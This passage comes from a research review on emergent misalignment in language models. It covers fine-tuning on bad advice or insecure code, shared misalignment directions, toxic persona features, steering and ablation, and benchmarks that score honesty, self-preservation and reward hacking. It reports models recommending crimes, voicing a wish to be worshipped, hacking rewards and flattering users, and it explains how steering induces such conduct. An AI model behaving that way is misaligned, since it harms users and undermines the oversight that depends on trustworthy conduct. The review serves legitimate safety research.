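Medicine is a subject rather than a norm, so a narrow model might still use a general tendency to do harm that is active only on medical questions. Evans's team found something similar when they trained a model on ordinary recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The misbehaviour was confined to one subject but had spread from poisoning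 to theft. To prove that the norms themselves are separable, researchers would have to train a model to lie on every subject while it remained kind, law-abiding and careful.

### Whether good behaviour spreads

If bad behaviour spreads through a shared representation, good behaviour should too. Evans told Qureshi that he would expect a misaligned model to improve broadly after training on a few very ethical examples from one narrow domain, though he did not report a result. He added that there are many ways to be bad, while developers want one particular form of good conduct very reliably.

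Attempts to repair misaligned models provide some evidence. According to Betley and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI found that a modest number of good examples notably reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a different domain. Recovery may be slower than it appears, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, mostly because the good and bad replies differed in length. With lengths equalised, the models could still go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour, but they no longer recovered almost instantly.

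Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested the idea directly. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that had been trained only to be helpful and responded unsafely to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained it on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones paired with good replies. In the narrow versions of this training, all the harmful requests came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed requests about weapons from the harassment data and requests about misinformation from the illegal acts data, so that those categories would be new to the model when tested.

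Every narrow model became much safer, both in general and in the category missing from its training data. Even the worst one gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Models trained on all categories were safer still, so good training generalises to missing categories, but not completely.

The models may have learned a single norm, refusal, and applied it to new subjects. The training example printed in the paper is a refusal to help with a theft, and a model that learns to decline harassment requests can decline requests about weapons by the same habit. The experiments on jailbroken models suggest that refusal can change without much effect on a model's other behaviour. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test whether their models became more honest, more polite or better at code.

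Del Pinal and colleagues also report a result that goes beyond refusal. They retrained models on good replies that a larger model had written under one of four sets of principles, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue or subordination to humans. They then asked the retrained models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Replies based on consequences made a model more utilitarian, and replies based on duty made it more inclined to follow moral rules regardless of the outcome, even when all the harmful requests came from one category. The other two cases add little, because the subordinate models took on their expected outlook less clearly and the original model already agreed with virtue ethics. The researchers conclude that the training brings out distinct ethical characters and not just a generic good assistant. If good conduct were a single quantity, the four sets of replies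 should have differed mainly in how much of it they added.

### Training models to follow or break social norms

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each of three models to follow rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, and another version to break them. Both versions learned from the same set of about 2,900 everyday situations, each paired with a rule from a collection based on Reddit discussions. For the rule-breaking version, the examples were rewritten to break the rules, usually out of self-interest.

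Both kinds of training made Llama-3.2-11B less accurate in the domain it was trained on. On 1,819 new situations about fairness, it was correct in 92% of cases before training, 36% after learning to break the rules and 83% after learning to follow them. Accuracy was already high before training, so training on good behaviour had little room to improve it. After training on good behaviour, the model also stated one rule and acted on another in 25% of cases, compared with about 1% before.

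To see how the models behave when norms conflict, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant discovers a secret that the user is keeping from a partner. In the other, it learns that favouritism decided who got a job. The assistant must either reveal or conceal what it knows, and explain why. Two people classified a sample of the explanations without knowing which model had written them. Before the norm-breaking training, Llama cited safety rules in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. After it, Llama cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, in 85%. Pixtral-12B also shifted towards self-interest but often wrote incoherent replies. About 70% of Qwen-3.5-9B's explanations still cited moral principles after the training.

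This is weak evidence that unfairness spread to dishonesty. There were only 20 explanations for each combination of model version and prompt, so 85% means 17 explanations. The norm-breaking examples were also full of self-interested reasoning, and the models may have copied that style and its common phrases. The dilemmas are ambiguous too, because concealing a secret breaks a norm of honesty and revealing it breaks a norm of confidentiality. The paper treats confidentiality as the safe choice when describing its method, but treats concealment as the bad choice in its results.

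Instructions had a stronger effect than the training. When the system prompt told the norm-breaking Llama to be honest and fair, all of its sampled explanations appealed to moral principles. When the prompt told the untrained Llama to do the opposite, 85% of its explanations cited self-interest, the same share as after the norm-breaking training.

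## Whether badly trained models share one internal direction

A model trained on bad medical advice and a model trained on insecure code can give the same hostile answer because of different internal changes. If both were trained from the same original model, researchers can check whether the changes match by taking a direction from one and applying it to the other. If the one-axis view is right, all bad training should push the original model in the same direction, and removing that direction should restore good behavior whatever the training data was.

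### A direction that repaired another model

The main evidence that badly trained models share an internal direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers were misaligned. For each of the model's 48 layers, they then computed a "misalignment direction", the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. When they added a direction from the middle layers to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, up to half of its answers became misaligned.

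The removal tests used models with adapters, which are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed.

| Model | Direction removed | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | Its own, a different one for each layer | 11.25% | 0% |
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | Its own, the same one at every layer | 11.25% | 1% |
| Extreme sports, 336 adapters | The one from the medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |

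The most important result is in the last row, where a direction from a model trained on medicine removed more than three quarters of the misaligned answers of a model trained on sports. The team also reports cosines above 0.8 between directions from different misaligned models, about as high as the cosine between two estimates of the same direction in the study of clarifying questions.

However, the training sets were very similar in form. For each topic, GPT-4o listed subtopics, wrote harmless questions and then answered them in a subtly wrong way. The retrained models also answered the same eight test questions, and their bad answers repeatedly involved the same themes, such as sexism and illegal ways to make money. The team suspects that this is partly due to the questions. Two directions could therefore be similar partly because both reflect the difference between a sexist and a decent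 answer to the same question.

The team warned that the picture is more complex than a single direction. They trained a model with only one adapter, which could only add a fixed vector to the hidden state in varying amounts. That vector also caused misalignment, but it had a cosine of 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer. However, removing the difference-of-means direction from the adapter's vector lowered misalignment by 30%, and the changes that the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42. Very different vectors can thus have similar effects, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra allows.

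The researchers computed separate directions from answers about gender, medicine and money, and all three were similar to the general direction, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.95. But steering with the gender direction made every misaligned answer sexist. Of the medical model's nine adapters, two seemed to contribute specifically to bad medical advice and six to misbehaviour in general. One direction can be enough to switch misalignment on or off even if the misalignment has several dimensions.

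### Features for villains and sarcasm

OpenAI's explanation, that bad training strengthens a villainous character, comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one of eight fields, such as health, law and car repair, or on insecure code. They then looked for what had changed, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features that they had trained on ordinary text:

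1. Run the original and the retrained model on 44 test prompts, and record how active each feature is on average.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Subtract the ten features in the misaligned models to see whether their conduct improves.
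5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-play prompts meant to get a model to break its rules. Steering with it raised the original GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57%, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The rise in its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, including the models trained on code. It was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still passed the misalignment test.

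This is weaker evidence for convergence than it seems, because most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction, and different features caused different misbehaviour. The table gives the share of bad answers on three of the tests.

| Model | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors | Absurd or satirical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona feature | 54% | 0% | 1% |
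| GPT-4o steered with the sarcasm and satire feature | 43% | 22% | 39% |
| Trained on wrong advice (eight models) | 83–96% | 61–92% | 0–14% |
| Trained on insecure code | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Original GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Steering with the toxic persona feature made a model recommend crimes in half of its answers but did not make it less accurate. On the one-axis view, its accuracy should have fallen too. The result fits better with the feature representing a character, since a villainous character can still be knowledgeable. The insecure-code model misbehaved less than the others in every category, and its bad answers were more often about control or invasions of privacy than about harmful advice.

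Some evidence that these models adopt characters comes from their written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it occasionally wrote that it was taking on a new role, such as a "bad boy" persona. Models rewarded for correct answers mentioned other personas less often.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical, legal or security advice and chose 126 candidate features by their descriptions, 25 of which caused misalignment. The strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from training on bad advice. Random features from the same list of changed features almost never caused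 misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features produced three kinds of misbehaviour on the same prompt: a wish to be worshipped, lectures on the proper roles of men and women, and slogans to rally a crowd.

The researchers found that bad training had weakened a feature in Gemma 2 9B labeled "polite uncertainty markers". When they strengthened it in the medical model, misaligned answers fell from 27.50% to 1.25%. A shared direction for good conduct would explain this, but a model that hedges every sentence would also give less dangerous advice without one. In other models, strengthening features for safety warnings and for describing oneself as an assistant worked almost as well, so the intervention may simply have restored the assistant's usual character.

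### Similar directions for advice, unrelated ones for code

Li and colleagues found that misbehaviour weakens with distance from the training data, and they doubted that the convergence extends beyond advice. They extracted misalignment directions from retrained versions of two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and compared the directions at every layer. They also rewrote some training sets as code without changing the content. For example, a sentence stating a preference for out-of-tune recorder solos became a Python function that returns the sentence.

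| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
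| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Qwen rows are the most informative because they vary content and format separately. The directions for dangerous medical advice and odd taste in music have a cosine of 0.80 when both are ordinary conversation, even though the topics have little in common. The directions for dangerous medical advice in two different formats have a cosine of only 0.46. A good part of the agreement between the advice models may therefore come from their conversational format.

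Rewriting the data also lowered the rate of misaligned answers, by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues attribute this to the test questions, which resemble requests for advice more than requests for code. If so, rewriting insecure code as advice should raise the rate. The paper is unclear on whether it does. The introduction describes advice as the more harmful format, but the results describe drops both when code is rewritten as advice and when advice is rewritten as code.

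After training on bad medical advice, OLMo 3.1 32B gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If the insecure-code direction represented misalignment in general, removing it should have lowered the rate.

Soligo's slides on the convergence list insecure code among the models that share a direction but give no separate cosine for it. The two teams used different models, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but the documented transfer, from the medical to the sports model, is between two kinds of advice.

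### Whether low rates or format can explain the conflict

The misalignment in this test may have been too rare to measure well. The medical OLMo misbehaved about a quarter as often as the models in the original removal tests with 336 adapters. If each of the eight questions had 30 answers, for example, the drop from 4.48% to 1.30% would be from about 11 misaligned answers to three, and the rise to 15.28% would be to about 37. Chance could explain much of the drop, but hardly the rise.

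Rare misbehaviour could also make the insecure-code direction inaccurate, since an average over a few bad answers is noisy. Domingues and colleagues found that insecure code is a weak cause of misalignment in many open models. Noise would push a cosine towards zero and could explain the −0.04, but it would not explain the ablation result, because removing a mostly random direction should change little. Li and colleagues also found substantial malice in insecure-code models on ordinary user requests, with an average score of 28 out of 100 across four models.

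Output format explains the results in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) better than misalignment does. Syed trained four small models from different families on insecure code. Before training, the models put code into 4 of 115 answers to questions unrelated to programming. Afterwards they did so in 43 to 76. Syed computed a direction by subtracting the original model's average hidden state from the retrained model's, and partly removing it lowered the number of answers with unwanted code by 21 to 51. Syed counts this as a reduction in misalignment, but the measure only detects code, which can appear in an answer that isn't malicious, so the direction may be mostly one for writing code.

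This study is small and has other weaknesses. One model, when trained on secure code, showed an effect size of exactly zero, which is surprising because any training normally moves the hidden states a little. Directions that Syed translated from one model family to another reduced unwanted code, but random directions reduced it by about as much.

A mixture of conduct and format could even produce the ablation that backfired. Suppose g, a direction for bad conduct, and f, a direction for prose as opposed to code, are perpendicular unit vectors. The medical direction is g + f, because the medical model's bad answers are prose. The insecure-code direction is g − f, because that model's bad answers contain more code. The cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions is 0, even though both contain g in full.

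Now take a hidden state h = g + 2f from the medical model, and remove the insecure-code direction. With u = (g − f)/√2, the reading h · u is −1/√2, and the ablation gives

h′ = h − (h · u)u = g + 2f + ½(g − f) = 1.5g + 1.5f

The component for bad conduct has risen from 1 to 1.5. Ablation sets the reading along a direction to zero, so it raises a negative reading, as steering towards the direction would. The result of Li and colleagues may therefore mean that the insecure-code direction does affect conduct in the medical model, provided that model's average reading along it is negative. That average is easy to measure. Comparing the result with the ablation of random directions would also help, and computing both directions from prose answers alone would help more.

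The conflict could also arise without any confound if misalignment has several dimensions. In the data of Domingues and colleagues, the misalignment rate on the eight questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in how 104 retrained models behaved on eight kinds of misconduct. It accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. A direction found with those eight questions will probably reflect hostility much better than deception.

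### Six vectors in three clusters

An informal forum post reaches a conclusion close to that of Li and colleagues. It compares steering vectors from six retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors from two models that separate teams had trained on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.85. The cosine was 0.75 between the vectors for financial and sports advice, and 0.41 between those for profane and malicious replies. The cosines between these three clusters were near zero or negative. For example, the cosine between the average medical vector and the average profane or malicious vector was −0.18.

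The profane model's training replies were helpful apart from their language, so they broke only a norm of manners. On the one-axis view, the model's vector should still resemble the medical one, but its cosine with the first medical vector was −0.24.

This is weak evidence, though. The analysis is a draft, and it describes a dominant shared component in one place and fully independent mechanisms in another. Each condition has one vector, taken from the layer where steering worked best. That layer differed slightly between models, which lowers the cosines for reasons unrelated to conduct. The training sets also differed in ways other than which norm they broke. The separation between medical and financial advice conflicts with the cosine of 0.77 in OLMo.

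The steering results do not fit independent mechanisms well either. Vectors from the profane and malicious models were 57 to 64% effective in the advice models, although they were nearly perpendicular to some of the advice models' own vectors. Vectors from the advice models were only 12 to 15% effective in the profane and malicious models.

### Shared attention heads in three advice models

Different directions can come from the same components, so Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the misalignment to attention heads. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 hidden state towards the misalignment direction.

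Three of the five most influential heads were the same in all three versions. If each top five were a random draw from the 368 candidates, the expected number shared by all three would be below 0.001. The researchers then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model's heads while the version wrote its answers.

| Training data | No change | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
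|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing a few heads removed most of the misaligned answers in two of the three models without making the answers less coherent. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between retrained models. In a test on fixed answers, copying the heads' output from one model into another restored 59 to 119% of their original effect on the preference for bad answers.

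The study is small, with nine test prompts and 144 answers per condition. The overlap is less surprising than the chance figure suggests, because the researchers computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model. All three training sets also use the advice format, and none contains insecure code. A model trained on insecure code or rude replies would be a better test, since the results of Li and colleagues suggest that its heads could differ.

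### A persona subspace that exists before bad training

All the directions so far come from models that had already gone wrong or from a search guided by such models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) searched the original Qwen2.5-14B instead. Nadaf had the model write a neutral reply and then read it twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the words of the reply are identical, any difference in the hidden states over those words must come from the description.

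For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. Together they span a subspace, a set of directions that includes all their combinations. The overlap of two such subspaces is

overlap = (sum of the 16 squared cosines between their basis vectors) / 4

The overlap score is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0008 for random ones in this model. The four domains averaged 0.513, and code overlapped as much as the others. Contrasts of formal and casual style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high overlap between domains is not remarkable by itself. But only 18% of the common persona subspace overlapped with the common style subspace.

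The interventions are more persuasive than the overlap. Nadaf removed the subspace from the hidden state throughout training on bad advice, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any bad training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is hard to explain unless the original model already has some internal structure that bad training can act on.

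It is less clear what that structure represents. The model trained without the subspace also failed to learn to give bad advice in its training domain, so the removal may have left it unable to imitate any bad speaker. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the trained model must produce the rest by other means or compensate for the removal. The subspace also had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the assistant's normal character, although removing only the part perpendicular to that direction still prevented all misalignment. Recklessness is both a character trait and a breach of a norm, so the experiment does not show whether the subspace represents character or norm-breaking.

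Nadaf's single-author study tested one model. In three published versions of that model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, the changes in the hidden state had a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters. The evidence on insecure code was weaker. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, less than after training on the same code presented as teaching material (4.5 to 8.0%), so the study did not reproduce the original effect of intent. *An Emergent Mirage* casts more doubt on the whole search, reporting only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. Nadaf objects that this conclusion relies on cosine similarities between successive stages of training, with no random baseline.

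### A norm axis, a character or closeness to the training data

The advice models clearly share something, which could be a general axis for norm-following, a type of character the model takes on, or an effect of how closely the test prompts resemble the training data. These explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | A prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| General norm axis | Breaking any norm, even through clumsy code or bad spelling, weakens all the others |
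| Type of character | The model keeps the norms that its character would keep and picks up harmless traits that belong to the character |
| Closeness to the training data | Misbehaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data, whichever norm they test |

The closeness explanation has the most systematic evidence, including Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports it with a different design. Each model learned to misbehave in one task, such as tutoring, and one subject. The misbehaviour carried over to new subjects when the task stayed the same, but fell sharply when the task changed, even when the subjects were similar.

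Li and colleagues also compared the retrained models with original models that they had only prompted to be evil, either with an instruction to act maliciously or with eight examples of evil answers. They reasoned that if bad training installs an evil character, the retrained and prompted models should show the same pattern. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and malice for models trained on insecure code and for the two kinds of prompting.

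| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average malice (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | 28 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 | 50 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 17 |

Retrained models show the same pattern in all four cases, while the prompted models vary widely. In OLMo, however, instructing the model to be evil produced as strong a correlation as training did. The comparison rules out a character that is equally active on every request, but training could still have tied a character to certain kinds of request, making the model more likely to adopt it on familiar prompts.

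Distance also fails to predict the effects of smaller changes to a question. Adding a few random tokens shifted the average malice of the answers by 51 to 74 points between versions of the same question. Across these versions, distance correlated with malice at only −0.12 to −0.06. The misalignment direction did better in some models, with correlations of −0.06 to 0.69. Li and colleagues got the highest correlations, 0.53 to 0.75, by fitting a new direction to each retrained model's malice scores. These scores are imprecise, since the judge model's ratings correlated at only 0.60 with a human's.

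A more basic problem is that closeness to the training prompts explains where misbehaviour appears but not why it occurs at all. Li and colleagues measure distance from those prompts, which is the same whether the answers to them are secure or insecure, yet only the insecure answers make a model malicious. Something about those answers must therefore cause the misbehaviour, and a norm axis or a character could explain how.

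The evidence favours, though not conclusively, a direction that represents a character over one that represents norm-following. Training GPT-4o on insecure code had little effect when a teacher had asked for the code, since writing it then reveals nothing bad about the author. The toxic persona feature led to responses involving crimes but not factual errors. Training on harmless facts about Hitler was enough to bring out his political views. A norm-following direction could also explain the teaching result, because no norm is broken there, but it doesn't obviously explain the other two.

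Vetter and colleagues traced their features to a likely origin in ordinary web text, and found that both the characters in the text and its format affect whether training on it causes misalignment. The documents that activated the features most strongly were often stories about villains and domination. Training on the original documents did not produce coherent misalignment. But when Gemma 3 27B was trained on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from these documents, up to 10.42% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.96% for questions and answers based on random documents. They suggest that bad training attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one.

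The prediction that would best support a norm axis remains untested. Researchers could train a model on the replies of a swindler who is always courteous, spells perfectly and writes clean code. If the model has a norm axis, its manners, spelling and code should get worse along with its honesty, whereas if it learns the swindler's character, they should stay the same or improve. Researchers would test each norm on prompts equally far from the training data, so that differences in distance couldn't explain the results. They could then train a model on the replies of an honest, kind adviser who is rude and careless about spelling, and see whether it starts to lie.

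## Correlations between kinds of good conduct across models

If a single direction governed norm-following, models would differ mainly in how strongly they expressed it, and a model that followed one norm better than other models would usually follow the rest better too. Researchers can check this from behaviour alone. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction.

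The 904 scenarios put the model under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (exactly the bad behaviour) to 5 (exemplary), using a list of good and bad signs. On 50 scenarios that people also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84, although Claude and the people often picked out different bad signs.

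### A general factor in 37 behaviours

About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with a mean of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%. Petrova and Burden call the observed first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

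The strongest correlation, 0.94, was between deception and boundary erosion, but these two measures are more similar than their names suggest. The deception score measures whether a model refuses to take part in deceptive practices. One boundary-erosion scenario starts with password tips and ends with a request for ways into someone else's account. A model that readily declines dubious requests would do well on both. The benchmark doesn't test manners, grammar or code quality, so its general factor covers a narrower range of norms than the one-axis view does.

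Self-preservation was the exception, correlating negatively with most other behaviours (as low as −0.26) and with the general factor (−0.11). Petrova and Burden interpret this as a sign that models with better conduct are less inclined to preserve themselves. But in their scoring example, a model earns a 5 for supporting a switch that can shut it down. If all the scores run that way, the negative correlation means that better-behaved models supported the switch slightly less. The correlations may also be noise, since a correlation across 24 models has to reach about 0.40 in size to be statistically significant.

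Twenty-four models is a small sample for estimating correlations among 37 behaviours, which form 666 pairs. An observed correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.77. The models are also not independent. Anthropic's three came first, second and fourth, and Mistral's three came last, so the effective sample size may be closer to nine, the number of developers, than to 24. A large general factor would probably still appear in a bigger sample, but the ranking of individual correlations might change.

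### How separate norms can rise together

Suppose that developers write separate training examples for each behaviour, and that some developers do all of this work more carefully than others. The score of model m on behaviour i is then

x(i, m) = c(m) + e(i, m)

where c is the care that went into the model and e is whatever affects that one behaviour. If c and e vary equally across models, any two behaviours have a correlation of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. With 37 such behaviours, the first component explains (1 + 36 × 0.5) / 37, or 51% of the variance.

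The directions for honesty and privacy could still be perpendicular inside every one of these models. Steering a model towards honesty would then leave its handling of private data unchanged, and the general factor would reflect differences between developers.

The results give this explanation some support. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, a gap that Petrova and Burden attribute partly to greater investment in alignment training. They also accept that developers could have produced the factor by applying similar training to every objective.

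General ability is another possible common cause. Among the 19 models with a score on a capabilities index, that score correlated with the alignment factor at 0.72, so it accounts for about half of the factor's variance. If ability affects each behaviour only through the factor, adjusting for ability would lower a typical correlation between two behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36. More capable models seem to behave better generally, but ability alone does not explain these correlations.

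Psychologists have argued over the same inference for more than a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a general factor that statistically summarises correlations from one that causes them. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the statistical factor can exist without the causal one. He proposed that every test draws on many small, unrelated abilities, and that two tests correlate because some of those abilities overlap. If each behaviour depended on a random 54% of a thousand unrelated, equally important skills, such as noticing that a request has escalated, the average correlation between behaviours would be 0.54 even without a general skill.

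Krakauer also explains that models are a poor substitute for a random sample of people because developers build each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text and optimise them for known tests. In 19 models, one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. That would be weak evidence that a model uses the same internal direction for mathematics and programming.

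### The taste of a single judge

A judge biased towards a certain style, such as calm and well-organised replies, would give a model with that style higher scores on all 37 behaviours. This bias would become part of c(m) in the formula above, so even unrelated behaviours would correlate.

Petrova and Burden had an OpenAI model and a Google model score about 450 of the conversations that Claude had scored. Their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72, and Claude showed almost no extra favouritism towards Claude models. This makes favouritism an unlikely explanation, but the three judges could agree because they have similar preferences.

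There is some evidence that models' descriptions of themselves agree more with judge models' ratings than with people's. In Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people and three judge models rated the same answers. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's at 0.44. On responsiveness, a broad quality of being a good assistant, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 and with people's at 0.18. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after adjusting for length and formatting. Contreras considers this suggestive rather than established, and the difference only just reached significance.

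A judge's overall impression can also affect its scores for separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models as graders of student essays and found that scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained people. Petrova and Burden's judge gave each conversation a single score, which prevents the effect within a conversation. However, the judge might still favour a manner that a model shows in all its conversations. They could test for this by assigning different judges to different behaviours. If such a preference matters, scores for behaviours with the same judge should correlate more than scores for behaviours with different judges.

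### From refusal statistics to a shared mechanism

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, recorded which harmful requests 61 model configurations refused. The first factor in the refusals was 7.37 times as large as the second. From this correlation, they conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared internal mechanism rather than separate circuits for each topic.

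The conclusion may be right for refusal, but the factor analysis does not establish it. The same correlations could arise if careful developers trained separate refusals for weapons, theft and fraud. Many of the 61 configurations are also the same model at different sampling settings, and on a second dataset the ratio was only 3.31. Zhang and colleagues cite better evidence from inside models, where earlier work found that a single direction mediates refusal. That work covers only one norm, so it doesn't show whether refusal shares its direction with honesty or good manners.

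### One training method with opposite effects

Changing how a model is trained gives more information than comparing finished models, because the researcher knows what changed. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to respond similarly to related prompts, usually without labelled answers. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families, and made separate copies, each trained to show one of four faults. They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs.

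Activation consistency training had some of the largest effects. It pairs a plain request, such as finding the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with a version in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Training makes the model's hidden states for the second prompt more like those for the first. A related method, bias-augmented consistency training, does this with the model's written answers instead. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

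| Fault | Activation consistency training | Bias-augmented consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Reliance on a misleading cue | +9.5 | −13.2 |

Activation consistency training reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but reduced sycophancy in only two of 20. The rise in sycophancy under the second method was not statistically significant.

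Africa and Mani think the difference comes from how stable the faults are. A model can cheat on a task in many ways, such as guessing test cases or repeating a question to inflate a count, so its cheating varies and pressure towards consistency disrupts it. Sycophantic replies follow one template of agreement and praise, which the same pressure reinforces. As evidence, they found that the outputs of a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. This comparison between two models does not directly measure how stable a fault is within one model.

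The pattern has exceptions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points across the base Llama models but did not rise in the instruction-tuned ones. In a few exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, some methods increased reward hacking. Earlier researchers also found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, but they started with models that mostly gave sound answers to plain prompts.

These results are weaker evidence against the one-axis view than they first appear. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in models that had learned to hack rewards, and increased sycophancy in other models that had learned to flatter. No single model is known to have improved on one and worsened on the other. The training may strengthen whatever a model already does most reliably, which would have opposite effects in the two groups even if all norms shared an axis.

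A secondary result is more informative because it concerns the same models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell in most of their runs, so many models must have improved on one norm while getting worse on another. However, the starting compliance score was so low that it could hardly fall, and part of the rise may have come from models getting better at writing useful answers of any kind.

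### Conventions that models have to infer

The norms discussed so far are familiar from training text. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used arbitrary ones, such as including a smiley or beginning every message with the invented word "gramblix". The small model Gemma-3 4B joined two other agents that knew the rule, and they discussed exam questions. If the newcomer's message broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." It could learn the rule by watching them and by noticing when they gave that answer.

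The model mostly failed when it had only a memory of past discussions, so the researchers added a second model to edit its messages to fit the community. They tried several designs and three models in this role, but success still varied enormously from one convention to another.

| Convention | Share of messages that followed it |
|---|---|
| At least three paragraphs | 66% |
| Exactly three paragraphs | 21% |
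| The symbol ± somewhere | 65% |
| "Drendal" in place of every "and" | 12% |
| The word "true" exactly twice | 5% |
| A left-pointing arrow somewhere | 0% |

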